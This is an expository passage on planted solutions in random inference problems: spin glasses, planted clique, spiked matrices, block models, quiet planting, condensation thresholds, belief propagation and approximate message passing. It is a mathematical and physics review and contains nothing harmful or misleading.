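# Planted solutions in random energy landscapes and the computational hardness of recovering them

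## What does it mean to hide a solution in a random energy landscape?

A planted problem is a random computational problem made by choosing the answer first and then generating data from it. For example, one can draw a random network, then pick a small group of nodes and connect them all to each other. One can also multiply a vector by its own transpose to form a matrix, then add random noise. The solver gets only the resulting data and has to find the answer. Statisticians, computer scientists and physicists study these problems partly as simple models of clustering and decoding, and partly because the answer is known in advance, so they can measure exactly how much of it a method recovers.

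Physicists picture a planted problem as an energy landscape in which every candidate answer has a height. The better the candidate fits the data, the lower its height. Noise fills the landscape with random valleys, and the planted answer lies at or near the bottom of a deep one. Much of the interest is in problems where that valley exists but no known fast algorithm finds it.

### From a hidden answer to an energy

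In *Statistical physics of inference*, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) describe the construction using a teacher and a student. The teacher draws a configuration x* of N variables, called the planted solution or ground truth, from a prior distribution P(x). The teacher then draws data Y from the likelihood P(Y|x*), which specifies how the data depend on x* and how noisy they are. The student receives Y but not x* and tries to recover x* from Y.

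Bayes' formula gives the probability of each candidate x once the student has seen the data, the posterior distribution:

P(x|Y) = P(Y|x) P(x) / P(Y).

Now define an energy E(x) = −ln P(Y|x) − ln P(x). The posterior becomes

P(x|Y) = e^(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−E(x)) over all configurations. This is a Boltzmann distribution, the law by which a physical system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), here with T = 1. The translation is exact. The data correspond to the frozen-in randomness of a disordered material, Z is what physicists call the partition function, and the most probable x is the ground state.

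Most of the theory assumes the Bayes-optimal setting, in which the student knows the prior and the likelihood exactly and lacks only x*. In this setting, x*, given the data, is distributed like a draw from the posterior. Averaged over instances, two independent posterior draws therefore agree with each other exactly as much as one draw agrees with x*. This equality lets the student estimate how close a guess is to x* without knowing x*. It typically fails if the student has the wrong prior or the wrong noise level.

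The symmetry also shows that recovering the planted solution x* and minimising E, though closely related, can have different answers. A typical draw at temperature 1 can have much higher energy than the minimum, and so can x*. Zdeborová and Krzakala point out that when there are about as many observations as unknowns, the minimum tends to overfit the noise. The student then does better by computing each variable's marginal (the probability of each of its values) and guessing from those.

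### What counts as finding it

To judge whether data contain a planted solution, we compare them with data from a null model, which are of the same kind but have no planted solution. For example, a system of linear equations y = Fx with more equations than unknowns has no solution if y is random. If the teacher instead computes y = Fx*, then x* is a solution, and the entries of y are correlated because they all depend on x*.

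Detection means deciding whether the planted or the null model produced the data, with both kinds of error becoming vanishingly rare as the problem grows. In *Statistical Physics of Inference and Bayesian Estimation*, Krzakala, Zdeborova and colleagues compare the two models for a spin glass, a model magnet whose spins interact through random couplings. They show that planting multiplies the probability of each set of couplings by its partition function Z, divided by the average of Z under the null model. If Z hardly varies between null instances, planted and null data have nearly the same distribution and detection fails.

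Recovery means estimating x*, and success is usually measured by the overlap. For variables that take the values +1 and −1, the overlap between a guess x̂ and x* is the average of x̂ᵢxᵢ* over all i. It is 1 for a perfect guess and close to 0 for a random one. For variables that are labels, such as colours, the overlap is the fraction of correct labels minus the fraction expected by chance. Weak recovery means an overlap that stays above zero as N grows, and exact recovery means getting every variable right. Detecting a planted solution does not guarantee that one can recover it, and *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) lists results on the two tasks separately in its review of patterns hidden in random graphs.

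In this literature, a fast algorithm is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. It only has to succeed on typical instances. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, requires a success probability that tends to 1, taken over both the random instance and any randomness in the algorithm. The hidden solution x* must therefore be random too, because if the hidden clique always sat on the same vertices, an algorithm could output those vertices without looking at the graph.

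Classical complexity theory mostly concerns the worst case. Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová (2022) recall in *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* that finding the ground state of many spin glasses is NP-hard. An algorithm that did this quickly for every choice of couplings would therefore also solve hundreds of other problems that most researchers believe are intractable. But the couplings that make the problem hard might be rare and contrived. A planted problem with random data can be easy on nearly every instance even if its worst instances are intractable, so evidence for typical-case hardness has to come from elsewhere.

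### A planted solution in a table of random energies

The simplest landscape has no structure at all. Derrida (1980), in *The Random Energy Model*, proposed a simplified glass with 2^N configurations whose energies are independent Gaussian random numbers. Give them mean zero and variance N/2. The expected number of configurations with energy near −εN is then, ignoring factors that matter little for large N,

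2^N × e^(−ε²N) = e^(N(ln 2 − ε²)).

For ε below √(ln 2) (about 0.833), the exponent is positive and the table holds exponentially many entries at that depth. For larger ε, the expected number shrinks towards zero, so almost no table has an entry that deep. The minimum therefore sits near −0.833N. Random coding arguments in information theory use the same counting rule, as the lecture notes *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) explain. The minimum approaches this limit slowly. At N = 40, a correction formula in *Zero-temperature spinglass-ferromagnetic transition* (2014) gives a typical minimum of about −31.5, compared with −33.3 from −0.833N.

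Planting a solution means choosing one configuration at random and replacing its energy with −eN. If e exceeds 0.833, the planted entry lies below every other entry in the table. According to *Large deviations in spin-glass ground-state energies*, the probability that an unplanted table reaches the same depth falls as e^(−N(e² − ln 2)); for N = 40 and e = 1 it is about two in ten million. Knowing the lowest entry is therefore enough both to detect the planted solution and to recover it exactly. At e = 0.7 the planted entry no longer stands out, because about 210 ordinary entries lie below it when N = 40, and that number grows exponentially with N.

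If the planted energy is set to exactly −eN, a solver who knows e can find x* by searching for that value, even if other entries are lower. To avoid this, we can instead shift the chosen energy down by eN and leave its random part in place. Dividing the shifted Gaussian density by the unshifted one then gives a posterior proportional to e^(−2eEₓ), where Eₓ is the table's entry for x. This is the Boltzmann distribution of Derrida's model at temperature 1/(2e). Derrida had found that the model freezes into its lowest states below temperature 1/(2√(ln 2)), which equals 1/(2e) when e = √(ln 2). Below that value of e, the posterior spreads over exponentially many entries. Above it, nearly all the probability is on x*.

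Niles-Weed and Zadik (2020), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Tensor PCA*, proved a theorem that covers this cleaner version, in which one of M mutually orthogonal candidate signals is hidden in Gaussian noise. Below a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 ln M, no estimator achieves a non-vanishing correlation with the signal, and just above it, nearly perfect recovery is possible. With M = 2^N and the noise rescaled to variance N/2, their threshold is again 0.833N. The toy model therefore has no intermediate range of signal strengths where a solver can recover only part of the answer.

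Because the energies are independent, reading an ordinary entry rules out only that entry, and no search order is better than any other. At N = 40 the table has 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12, entries, so the solver needs about 5.5 × 10^11 checks on average. At a billion checks a second, that takes about nine minutes. At N = 100 the same machine would need about 2 × 10^13 years.

### Why the table proves little about computation

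The search takes time exponential in N because the table has 2^N entries. Polynomial time means polynomial in the length of the input, and the input here is the table. A solver that reads every entry once therefore takes time proportional to the size of the input, which is about as fast as algorithms get. So this example doesn't prove that planted problems can be exponentially hard.

A solver that requests energies one at a time, instead of holding the whole table, does need exponentially many requests, but only because the energies are independent. No landscape with a short description has independent energies. *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) notes that in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the standard spin glass in which every pair of spins interacts, only about N² couplings fix all 2^N energies. Two configurations that differ in a few spins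 have nearly the same energy. Derrida openly presented independence as a crude approximation that makes the model solvable, but it removes the correlations an algorithm could use. When energies are correlated, a solver can lower the energy by flipping one spin at a time, or ignore the energies and work directly on the couplings, for instance by computing the leading eigenvector of the coupling matrix.

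Number partitioning has an even shorter description. It asks for a split of n random numbers into two groups whose sums are as nearly equal as possible, so the n numbers determine the imbalance, or difference between the sums, of all 2^n splits. *Planted Random Number Partitioning Problem* (2023) plants a split by drawing the numbers on the condition that that split's imbalance is at most 3^(−n), whereas the best split of unconditioned numbers has an imbalance of order 2^(−n). As in the table, the planted solution lies far below anything that occurs by chance. But the input here is short, so it is meaningful to ask whether a fast algorithm can find the split.

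The mathematics of the random energy model can also describe a computationally easy problem. Narang, Perkins and Wee (2026), in *Optimal Detection of Planted Stars via a Random Energy Model*, hide a star, meaning one hub vertex with k extra edges, in a random graph with n vertices and m edges in total. For k well above (ln n)² and well below √n, the ratio of a graph's probability with a planted star to its probability without one behaves like the partition function of a random energy model with one energy per vertex. Its transition comes at m = k²n/(4 ln n), the counterpart of Derrida's freezing point. The star is undetectable when m is above this value, but when m is below it, a solver can detect the star by checking whether the largest degree in the graph is unusually high. Even at the transition, no test does noticeably better than this one. The check is quick because the "table" of energies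 has only n entries, so a freezing transition is not by itself evidence of hardness. Finding the hub is also easier than finding the rest of the star. Near the transition, a solver has a fair chance of identifying the hub but cannot recover even a constant fraction of the vertices at the other ends of the planted edges.

### Five models with short descriptions

Computational questions become serious when the data have polynomial length but the number of candidates is exponential, or at least superpolynomial. Most of the work concerns a few such models.

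The planted clique problem starts with a random graph on n vertices, where each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Adding every missing edge among k randomly chosen vertices then makes them a clique. The solver sees the resulting graph and must find the k vertices. The null model is the random graph without the added edges. The known fast algorithms need k to be of order √n, so we write k = κ√n.

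In the spiked matrix model, the teacher draws a vector x* with N entries, for example random signs, and gives the solver the matrix Y = x*x*ᵀ/√N + √Δ W, where W is a symmetric matrix of standard Gaussian noise. The null model is the noise alone, and a larger Δ makes the signal weaker relative to the noise. Because x* and −x* give the same matrix, the solver can recover x* only up to an overall sign.

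The spiked tensor model, or tensor PCA, replaces the matrix with an array that has p indices, T = λ v^(⊗p) + W, where v is a hidden unit vector and W is Gaussian noise. For p = 3, the entry in position (i, j, l) is λvᵢvⱼvₗ plus noise. The candidate that fits T best is the ground state of a spin glass whose spins interact in groups of p, with the entries of T as couplings, so Gamarnik and colleagues describe the signal as a low-energy state built into the glass's landscape. When λ = 0, the model is an ordinary spin glass with no planted signal.

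The stochastic block model is the standard model of communities in a network. The teacher divides n vertices into q groups of about equal size and joins two vertices with probability a/n if they share a group and b/n if they do not. The solver must recover the groups from the graph, up to renaming them. The mean degree is d = (a + (q−1)b)/q. The signal is θ = (a−b)/(a + (q−1)b), which equals 1 when every edge lies inside a group and 0 when the edges do not depend on the groups. Planted colouring is the special case a = 0, where no edge joins two vertices of the same group, so the groups are a valid colouring of the graph with q colours.

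Planted k-XORSAT is a binary version of the linear system y = Fx* above, and hides a string of N bits in a list of equations. Each equation gives the sum modulo 2 of k randomly chosen bits (k here is not the clique size). In the null model, a coin flip replaces that sum. In the noisy version, the teacher flips each right-hand side with probability η below 1/2. The energy of a candidate is then, up to a constant, the number of equations it violates times ln((1−η)/η). As η goes to zero, the energy per violation becomes infinite, and in the noiseless version only exact solutions remain.

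### Where the idea came from

Physicists studied a planted model before they called it that. In the early 1980s, Hidetoshi Nishimori studied spin glasses whose couplings are +1 more often than −1, and found that several quantities can be calculated exactly along a particular line in the plane of temperature and bias. He used a gauge transformation, which reverses any set of spins and changes the sign of every coupling between a reversed spin and an unreversed one, leaving all energies the same.

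Krzakala and colleagues use the same step to explain Nishimori's line. A teacher draws N random signs, then sets each coupling to +1 or −1 so that it agrees with the product of the two signs it connects with probability e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)). Reversing every spin whose planted sign is −1 turns the planted configuration into the one with all spins up. The couplings become independent with a fixed bias towards +1, which is Nishimori's model at inverse temperature β. The exact results on the line are thus facts about Bayes-optimal inference. Nicolas Sourlas made an early connection of this kind when he treated the decoding of error-correcting codes as a spin-glass problem at a finite temperature. Protein-folding theorists also planted solutions when they modelled a protein as a random energy model and gave one configuration, the native fold, an artificially low energy.

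Computer scientists came to planting through the search for problems that are hard on average. Mark Jerrum introduced the hidden clique in 1992 to study how a random local search fails, and Luděk Kučera observed in 1995 that a large enough clique can be found easily because its members have the highest degrees in the graph. Others then used planting as a proof technique for random constraint satisfaction problems such as colouring. Zdeborová and Krzakala say that work drew their attention to planting, and they later treated inference problems in general as planted versions of physical models.

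Planting has since become a routine tool for problems that have no hidden solution. *Near-optimal shattering in the Ising pure p-spin and rarity of solutions returned* (2024), for example, concerns an ordinary spin glass, where a typical low-energy configuration is difficult to obtain. The proof plants one, analyzes the landscape around it, and transfers the result to the unplanted glass. This works because the two models are close enough that events very unlikely in one are very unlikely in the other.

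## When do the data determine the planted solution?

Even a solver with unlimited computing time fails if the signal in the data is too weak, because too many candidates fit the data about equally well. The information-theoretic threshold is the signal strength at which such a solver starts to succeed. For the planted clique problem, counting the candidates is enough to find this threshold.

### Counting cliques

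In the null model, a given set of k vertices is a clique with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2), since each of its k(k−1)/2 pairs needs an edge. The expected number of k-cliques in a random graph on n vertices is therefore

E[N_k] = C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2),

where C(n, k) counts the sets of k vertices. When k is of order log n, C(n, k) is close enough to n^k for a leading-order estimate, and

log₂ E[N_k] ≈ k (log₂ n − k/2).

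This changes sign at k = 2 log₂ n. Random graphs contain huge numbers of cliques slightly smaller than that and almost never contain a larger one. The estimate is crude at ordinary sizes. For n = 1,000, it puts the threshold at about 20 vertices, but the exact expected number of cliques is about 17 at 15 vertices and 0.03 at 16.

Now suppose that someone plants a clique of k vertices. Every set of k vertices was equally likely to be chosen, and the remaining edges are coin flips, so the posterior is uniform over all the k-cliques in the graph. To recover the planted clique, the solver needs it to be the only one, or at least needs most of the others to overlap with it. Consider the cliques that keep all but l of the planted vertices and replace those l with outsiders. There are roughly n^l choices of outsiders, and each choice needs about l(k − l/2) lucky edges. The logarithm of their expected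 number is about

l (log₂ n − k + l/2).

If k exceeds 2 log₂ n by a constant factor, this expression is negative for every l from 1 to k, so a search through all sets of k vertices finds only the planted clique. If k is smaller than 2 log₂ n by a constant factor, the expression is largest at l = k, where it is positive. Nearly all k-cliques then share almost no vertices with the planted one, and the solver cannot recover even a fixed fraction of it.

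Detection fails below the same size. The clique count N_k corresponds to the partition function here, so planting multiplies the probability of each graph by N_k/E[N_k], which is close to 1 for nearly every graph when k-cliques are plentiful. According to *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions* (Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan, 2008), Ari Juels and Marcus Peinado were perhaps the first to compare planted and null graphs this way. They showed that planting a clique of (1+ε) log₂ n vertices barely changes the distribution of the graph, and suggested using planting as a one-way function, a cryptographic operation that is easy to carry out but hard to reverse.

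### The planted solution as a posterior sample

In the clique problem, the planted clique is just one of the k-cliques in the graph, and no statistic can tell it apart from the others. As noted earlier, x* is likewise distributed like a posterior draw in every Bayes-optimal problem. Physicists call this the Nishimori identity, and it follows from writing the joint probability of x* and Y in two ways:

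P(x*) P(Y|x*) = P(Y) P(x*|Y).

The left side describes what the teacher does, drawing x* first and then Y. The right side describes someone who draws Y first and then draws x* from the posterior. Both procedures produce the same pairs. Now let the student draw x from the posterior as well. Given Y, x* and x are independent draws from one distribution, just like two posterior samples x₁ and x₂. So for any function f of two configurations,

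E[f(x*, x)] = E[f(x₁, x₂)].

Let m be the average of xᵢxᵢ* over all i, where x is a posterior sample, and let q be the same average with x* replaced by a second posterior sample. Choosing this average as f gives m = q. Let v be the mean square of an entry of x*. The student's best estimate under squared error is the posterior mean. Its error per entry is v − 2m + q, which equals v − q because m = q. A single posterior sample has twice that error, 2(v − q).

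The identity also gives quantities that are usually hard to compute. One example is the equilibrium energy of a spin glass on a random graph of mean degree d, with a planted configuration and couplings generated at inverse temperature β. The product of a coupling and its two planted spins averages tanh β, and there are d/2 couplings per spin, so the planted energy per spin is −(d/2) tanh β. Zdeborová and Krzakala point out that the equilibrium energy at the same temperature must equal this value, so no simulation is needed to find it.

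A further consequence concerns replica symmetry breaking. In many spin glasses at low temperature, the overlap between two equilibrium samples (replicas) varies from one pair to the next, however large the system. In the Bayes-optimal setting, this overlap has the same distribution as the overlap between a sample and x*. The latter acts like the magnetisation of a magnet, which physicists expect to settle on a single value in a large system. If it does, the equilibrium state has no static replica symmetry breaking. Zdeborová and Krzakala noted that this step lacked a general proof. For the spiked matrix, Lelarge and Miolane (2016), in *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation*, proved that the squared overlap does converge to a single number if the entries of x* are bounded, at all but countably many noise levels. (Squaring removes the ambiguity of sign.)

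The posterior can still split into exponentially many clusters, provided that two samples nearly always land in different clusters and the overlap between them is nearly always the same. The identity applies only to the equilibrium state, and metastable states can violate it.

### A formula for the smallest possible error

For the spiked matrix Y = x*x*ᵀ/√N + √Δ W, the whole problem reduces to a function of the single number m. To see why, suppose that the student has an estimate x̂ⱼ of every entry except the i-th, made without using row i of Y. Weighting the entries of that row by these estimates gives

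(1/√N) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ x̂ⱼ ≈ m xᵢ* + √(Δm) w,

where w is a standard Gaussian. The signal is multiplied by m, the overlap between the estimates and x*. The noise has variance Δ times the mean square of the estimates, and the Nishimori identity makes that mean square equal to m. The row is thus worth as much as one noisy reading of xᵢ* with signal-to-noise ratio m²/(Δm) = m/Δ. A larger overlap on the other entries makes this reading more accurate.

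The replica-symmetric potential turns this into a free energy. In the form used by Antenucci, Franz and colleagues (2018), in *On the glassy nature of the hard phase in inference problems*, it is

φ(m) = m²/(4Δ) − E ln ∫ dx P(x) exp[ −(m/2Δ) x² + ((m/Δ) x* + √(m/Δ) w) x ].

The integral is the normalising constant of the posterior for a single entry. It sums over the values x, weighting each by its prior probability P(x) and by how well it agrees with the reading. The expectation E averages over x* and w. Minus the logarithm of a normalising constant is a free energy, so this single-site term is the free energy of one entry given everything else. Summing this term over all entries counts each Yᵢⱼ twice, once for i and once for j, and the term m²/(4Δ) corrects for the double counting.

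Setting the derivative of φ to zero gives the condition m = E[x* x̂], where x̂ is the posterior mean of x* given the single reading. If the student starts from estimates with overlap m, the readings must therefore lead to new estimates with the same overlap. Several values of m can satisfy this condition. The value m* that minimizes φ globally describes the equilibrium posterior, and the best possible estimate of the matrix x*x*ᵀ has mean squared error v² − m*² per entry. If x* has mean zero and m* = 0, this error is v², the same as from estimating every entry as zero.

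φ is related to the error through the mutual information, which measures how much Y reduces the uncertainty about x*. Per entry of x*, the mutual information tends to v²/(4Δ) + φ(m*). Its derivative with respect to 1/Δ is one quarter of the matrix error, so differentiating this limit gives a matrix error of v² − m*².

If the entries of x* are standard Gaussians, the integral has a closed form:

φ(m) = m²/(4Δ) − m/(2Δ) + ½ ln(1 + m/Δ).

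Its stationary points are m = 0 and m = 1 − Δ. When Δ is 1 or more, the minimum over non-negative m is at 0 and no method recovers anything. When Δ is below 1, the minimum is at 1 − Δ. At Δ = 1/2, for example, m* is 1/2 and the matrix error is 0.75. Lelarge and Miolane show that principal component analysis (PCA), which estimates x* by the leading eigenvector of Y, achieves this error exactly.

Random signs have the same threshold, Δ = 1, but when Δ is below 1, knowing that every entry is +1 or −1 lets the student do better than PCA. At Δ = 1/2, solving the condition on m numerically gives a smallest possible error of about 0.62, while PCA's error is still 0.75. Sparse signals can move the threshold. Suppose a fraction ρ of the entries equal ±1/√ρ, with random signs, and the rest are zero. Lelarge and Miolane find that for ρ below about 0.09, some recovery is possible at noise levels above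 Δ = 1, where the leading eigenvector carries no information about x*.

The best achievable error can also jump as the noise level Δ increases. Barbier, Dia and colleagues (2016), in *Mutual information for symmetric rank-one matrix estimation*, computed φ for a signal with 2% ones and 98% zeros. Somewhere between Δ = 0.0012 and Δ = 0.00125, the global minimum switches from a large overlap to a small one, and the error rises abruptly. PCA stops working at Δ = 0.0004, about a third of that noise level. Such a jump requires φ to have two minima, and the next section explains why the one that is not global matters for algorithms. The error does not vanish at any fixed Δ above zero, so exact recovery generally needs a stronger signal than this model provides.

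### From replica prediction to proof

Physicists derived this formula before mathematicians proved it in general. The difficulty is to average ln Z over the data, where Z is the normalising constant of the full posterior. The replica method uses the identity

ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the system that share the same data, and its average can often be calculated. Physicists calculate it for whole n, assuming that all the copies are equivalent, and extend the result to n = 0. The calculation does not guarantee that this last step is valid. Thibault Lesieur and colleagues proposed the general formula for low-rank matrices in 2015, using the closely related cavity method, which compares a system with and without one of its variables.

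Satish Korada and Nicolas Macris proved the case of random signs in 2009, and other proofs covered signals that were not too sparse. None of these proofs covered the noise levels where known algorithms do worse than the optimum. Barbier and colleagues covered those levels for entries that take finitely many values and potentials with at most three stationary points. They compared the matrix problem with a chain of coupled copies of it, on which message passing reaches the optimum, and showed that the chain has the same mutual information. Lelarge and Miolane then removed both restrictions with a different method. They gave the student a tiny fraction of the entries of x*, which forces the overlap to settle on one value without noticeably changing the mutual information, and then carried out the cavity calculation rigorously.

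The result also holds for many kinds of non-Gaussian noise. Barbier and colleagues use a universality theorem under which, for large N, the result depends on the noise only through its Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probability of an observation changes with the signal. A dense network with weak communities therefore has the same potential as a Gaussian matrix with a suitable Δ.

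### Quiet planting

In constraint satisfaction problems such as colouring a graph with q colours, the null model usually has solutions of its own, and planting adds one more. If the added solution leaves no detectable trace, the planting is called quiet.

Planting again weights each graph by Z/E[Z], where Z is now its number of proper colourings. Unlike the clique count at small k, Z can vary by large factors between null graphs. But if (ln Z)/n for a typical null graph tends to the same limit as (ln E[Z])/n, then Z for such a graph is smaller than its mean by at most a subexponential factor. An event that has exponentially small probability in the planted model is therefore also unlikely for a null graph paired with one of its colourings picked at random. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan used this argument to study typical solutions of colouring and satisfiability problems. They showed that the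 energy landscape around a planted solution is essentially the same as around a random solution of a null instance.

Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) named the phenomenon in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* and worked out how far it extends in graph colouring. Vertex degrees follow the same Poisson distribution in planted and null graphs, and the neighbourhood of a vertex looks like a random tree in both. Above a certain mean degree, the colourings of a null graph separate into exponentially many clusters, and colourings within a cluster resemble each other much more than those in different clusters. Planting adds one more cluster with the same properties as a typical existing one. In trials with five colours and 100,000 vertices, a local search program left about the same fraction of edges with endpoints of the same colour in planted and null graphs.

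As the mean degree rises, the clusters shrink and many disappear. Above a certain degree, the planted cluster holds more colourings than all the others combined. Above a higher degree, where null graphs have no proper colouring, only the planted cluster remains.

### Condensation

The degree at which the planted cluster takes over is also where null graphs change. Each edge rules out a fraction 1/q of all colour assignments, and there are dn/2 edges, so a simple estimate of the number of proper colourings is

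(ln Z)/n ≈ ln q + (d/2) ln(1 − 1/q).

This is exact for large n up to a mean degree called the condensation threshold. Beyond it, a null graph has exponentially fewer colourings than the formula gives, and according to the cavity method most of them lie in a few large clusters. For three colours, physicists conjecture that the threshold is d = 4, where the formula still gives about e^(0.29n) colourings. For large q, the threshold is close to (2q−1) ln q − 2 ln 2, about 0.4 below a degree at which colourings are known to have disappeared.

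At the time of Krzakala and Zdeborová's paper, rigorous proofs that planted and null graphs are equivalent covered degrees only up to d = 3.83 for three colours. In *Information-theoretic thresholds from the cavity method*, Coja-Oghlan, Krzakala and colleagues (2016) proved the cavity prediction of the condensation threshold for every number of colours q ≥ 3, and proved that this threshold coincides with the information-theoretic one. In the block model with more edges between groups than within them, no algorithm achieves a positive overlap below the threshold. Above it, some algorithm does, though it may need exponential time.

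To see why the two thresholds coincide, compare a planted graph and its planted colouring with a null graph and a random colouring of that graph. (The theorem works with soft constraints, which penalise matching endpoints without forbidding them, so every graph has Z > 0.) The ratio of the two probabilities is again Z/E[Z]. The average of its logarithm under the planted model, divided by n, measures how different the models are:

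average of (ln Z)/n over planted graphs − (ln E[Z])/n.

Planting favours graphs with large Z, so this difference is never negative. The same difference averaged over null graphs is never positive, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues showed that, for large n, both differences vanish up to the same threshold degree and not beyond it. Planted graphs therefore start to have too many colourings at the same degree where null graphs start to have too few.

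The threshold formula for sparse graphs is harder to evaluate than φ(m) because it requires optimising over entire probability distributions. In a spiked matrix, many weak signals about each entry of the planted vector add up to a Gaussian, which one number describes. A vertex in a sparse graph has too few neighbours for their signals to add up in this way.

*Charting the replica symmetric phase* (2017) strengthens the result for this block model with q ≥ 3. Below the threshold, if an event's probability tends to zero in one model, it also tends to zero in the other, a relation called contiguity. So no test can have both error rates tend to zero, although a test could still do slightly better than guessing.

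Quiet planting relies on symmetry between the possible values, and random satisfiability lacks it. A 3-SAT clause is satisfied when at least one of its three literals is true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. If the teacher draws clauses uniformly among those that x* satisfies, seven of the eight truth assignments to the literals are allowed, and any given literal is true in four of those seven. A variable that is true in x* therefore appears unnegated 4/7 of the time, so at any density of clauses a solver can do better than chance by setting each variable to match the majority of its appearances. The theorem of Coja-Oghlan and colleagues also does not cover the block model with more edges inside groups, because their balance condition fails there. The survey *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) describes condensation thresholds in asymmetric models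 as a major open challenge.

### The wrong noise level or the wrong prior

A solver with a mistaken model cannot beat the information-theoretic threshold, since that threshold assumes the solver knows the model exactly. How much worse the solver does depends on the mistake. When the model is wrong, m and q generally differ, so the error of the posterior mean is again v − 2m + q.

If each coupling in the earlier spin glass on a sparse random graph disagrees with the planted signs with probability η, Zdeborová and Krzakala's phase diagram gives recovery when d(1−2η)² > 1. For d = 5 and η = 0.1, the left side is 3.2. A student who assumes an error rate of η′ needs d(1−2η)(1−2η′) > 1 instead. In this example, a student who assumes more than 37.5% errors finds every marginal evenly split between +1 and −1 and learns nothing, even though the data are quite informative.

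A student who instead assumes too little noise samples at too low a temperature and may enter a spin-glass phase, with replica symmetry breaking and very slow simulations. Searching for the single most probable configuration is the zero-temperature extreme. Bandeira, Perry and Wein (2018), in *Notes on computational-to-statistical gaps*, explain that this method looks for one best state, while the optimal method looks for a large group of similar states whose total probability is high. Below the detection threshold, the most probable configuration is still a definite list of signs, with q = 1, but it has no overlap with x*, so its squared error is 2 per spin, compared with 1 for estimating zero for every spin.

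The student can often avoid both problems by learning the noise level from the data. In Zdeborová and Krzakala's procedure, the student guesses β, calculates the average energy at that β, and chooses the next β so that −(d/2) tanh β equals that energy, repeating until the value stops changing. The true β is a fixed point because it satisfies the Nishimori identity. If there are several fixed points, the student takes the one under which the data are most probable. This works only when the planted solution is detectable. Below the threshold, planting is quiet at every β up to the critical value, so to leading order the data are equally probable under all these values of β.

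Assuming the wrong prior sometimes changes the noise level at which recovery becomes possible. If the student assumes that the signal in the spiked matrix has Gaussian entries when they are really random signs, the error is the same as for a truly Gaussian signal, because the noise has no preferred direction. At Δ = 1/2 the error is 0.75, compared with 0.62 under the correct prior, but recovery still begins at Δ = 1. If the signal is sparse with ρ below 0.09, the Gaussian assumption does change the threshold. The student then recovers nothing for Δ above 1, although someone who knew the signal was sparse could recover part of it at some of those noise levels.

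## How far does message passing get, and where does it stall?

Computing the posterior mean directly requires summing over exponentially many configurations. Message passing algorithms are fast iterative methods for approximating that mean. In many planted problems they reach the best possible accuracy, and their performance can be predicted well enough to identify exactly where they fall short.

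### Belief propagation

Belief propagation (BP) suits problems where each observation involves only a few variables, such as the edges of a sparse graph. For every edge it stores two messages, one in each direction. The message from vertex v to vertex w is a probability distribution over the values of x_v. It estimates the marginal that x_v would have without the edge to w. If the edge between u and v contributes a factor ψ(x_u, x_v) to the posterior, the update is

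μ_{v→w}(x_v) ∝ P(x_v) × ∏_u Σ_{x_u} ψ(x_u, x_v) μ_{u→v}(x_u),

where u runs over all neighbours of v except w. The sum turns an estimate of x_u into evidence about x_v, and the product combines the evidence from different neighbours as if it were independent. Leaving out w prevents evidence that came from w from returning to it as if it were new. Once the messages stop changing, the same product over all the neighbours of v gives the estimated marginal of x_v.

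A round of updates takes time proportional to the number of edges, and a graph with 100,000 vertices and mean degree 5 has about 500,000 messages. On a tree, the neighbours of v are independent given x_v, so BP computes the exact marginals. A sparse random graph has loops, but most are long, so the neighbourhood of a typical vertex looks like a tree. Bandeira and colleagues describe BP as roughly a way of minimising the Bethe free energy, an approximation to the true free energy that depends only on the marginals of vertices and edges. The fixed points of BP are the stationary points of this function. On a graph with loops, BP may not converge, or it may converge to a stationary point other than the global minimum.

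The two-group block model shows how BP can fail. Each message can be written as one number, the probability of the first group minus that of the second. If all messages are zero, they stay zero and carry no information about the groups. Near this fixed point, each new message is the sum of about d incoming ones, each multiplied by θ. The true groups of two neighbours also have an average agreement of θ, so the part of the messages that points towards the true groups is multiplied by dθ² each round. It dies out below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, dθ² = 1, and grows above it. The condition d(1−2η)² > 1 for the planted spin glass comes from the same calculation, with 1−2η in place of θ.

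### From messages to AMP

In a dense problem such as the spiked matrix, every pair of variables shares an observation, so BP would need about N² messages. But each observation is weak, so the messages from one variable to different recipients are almost equal. Approximate message passing (AMP) replaces these messages with a single estimate x̂ᵢ for each variable.

The obvious way to do this is to multiply the current estimates by Y and convert each result into a posterior mean. That goes wrong because of feedback. The estimate of xᵢ affects the estimate of xⱼ at the next step, which affects the estimate of xᵢ one step later. Each of these round trips contributes about 1/N, but they all have the same sign and there are N of them, so together they matter. AMP subtracts their total:

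r^(t+1) = Y x̂^t/√N − Δ b_t x̂^(t−1), x̂^(t+1) = g(r^(t+1)).

Here g(r) is the posterior mean of an entry given the noisy reading r, and b_t is the average derivative of g at step t. The subtracted part is the Onsager term. g changes from step to step as the readings become more accurate. For random signs, g(r) = tanh(r/Δ), and Δb_t is 1 minus the average square of the current estimates. AMP therefore subtracts nearly the whole previous estimate in the early steps, when the estimates are close to zero.

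The algorithm stores the matrix and two vectors of N numbers. Each step takes about N² multiplications, roughly as much work as reading the data once. For N = 10,000 that is a hundred million, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second. David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer used the same simplification in 1977 to study spin glasses, long before anyone used it to recover signals.

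### One number predicts the accuracy

In a large system, a single recursion called state evolution predicts how accurate AMP is after each step. If the estimates have overlap m with x*, the next reading of each entry behaves like m xᵢ* + √(Δm) w, with Gaussian noise w, as in the derivation of φ(m). Taking the posterior mean of each reading gives the next overlap:

m_(t+1) = F(m_t), where F(m) = E[x* g(m x* + √(Δm) w)].

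The argument for this formula seems to need two false assumptions, that there is no Onsager term and that the noise matrix W is redrawn at every step. Bandeira and colleagues explain that the two errors cancel. Redrawing W would mainly remove the round trips, which the Onsager term already removes. Mathematicians have since proved that the recursion is exact as N grows, for any fixed number of steps.

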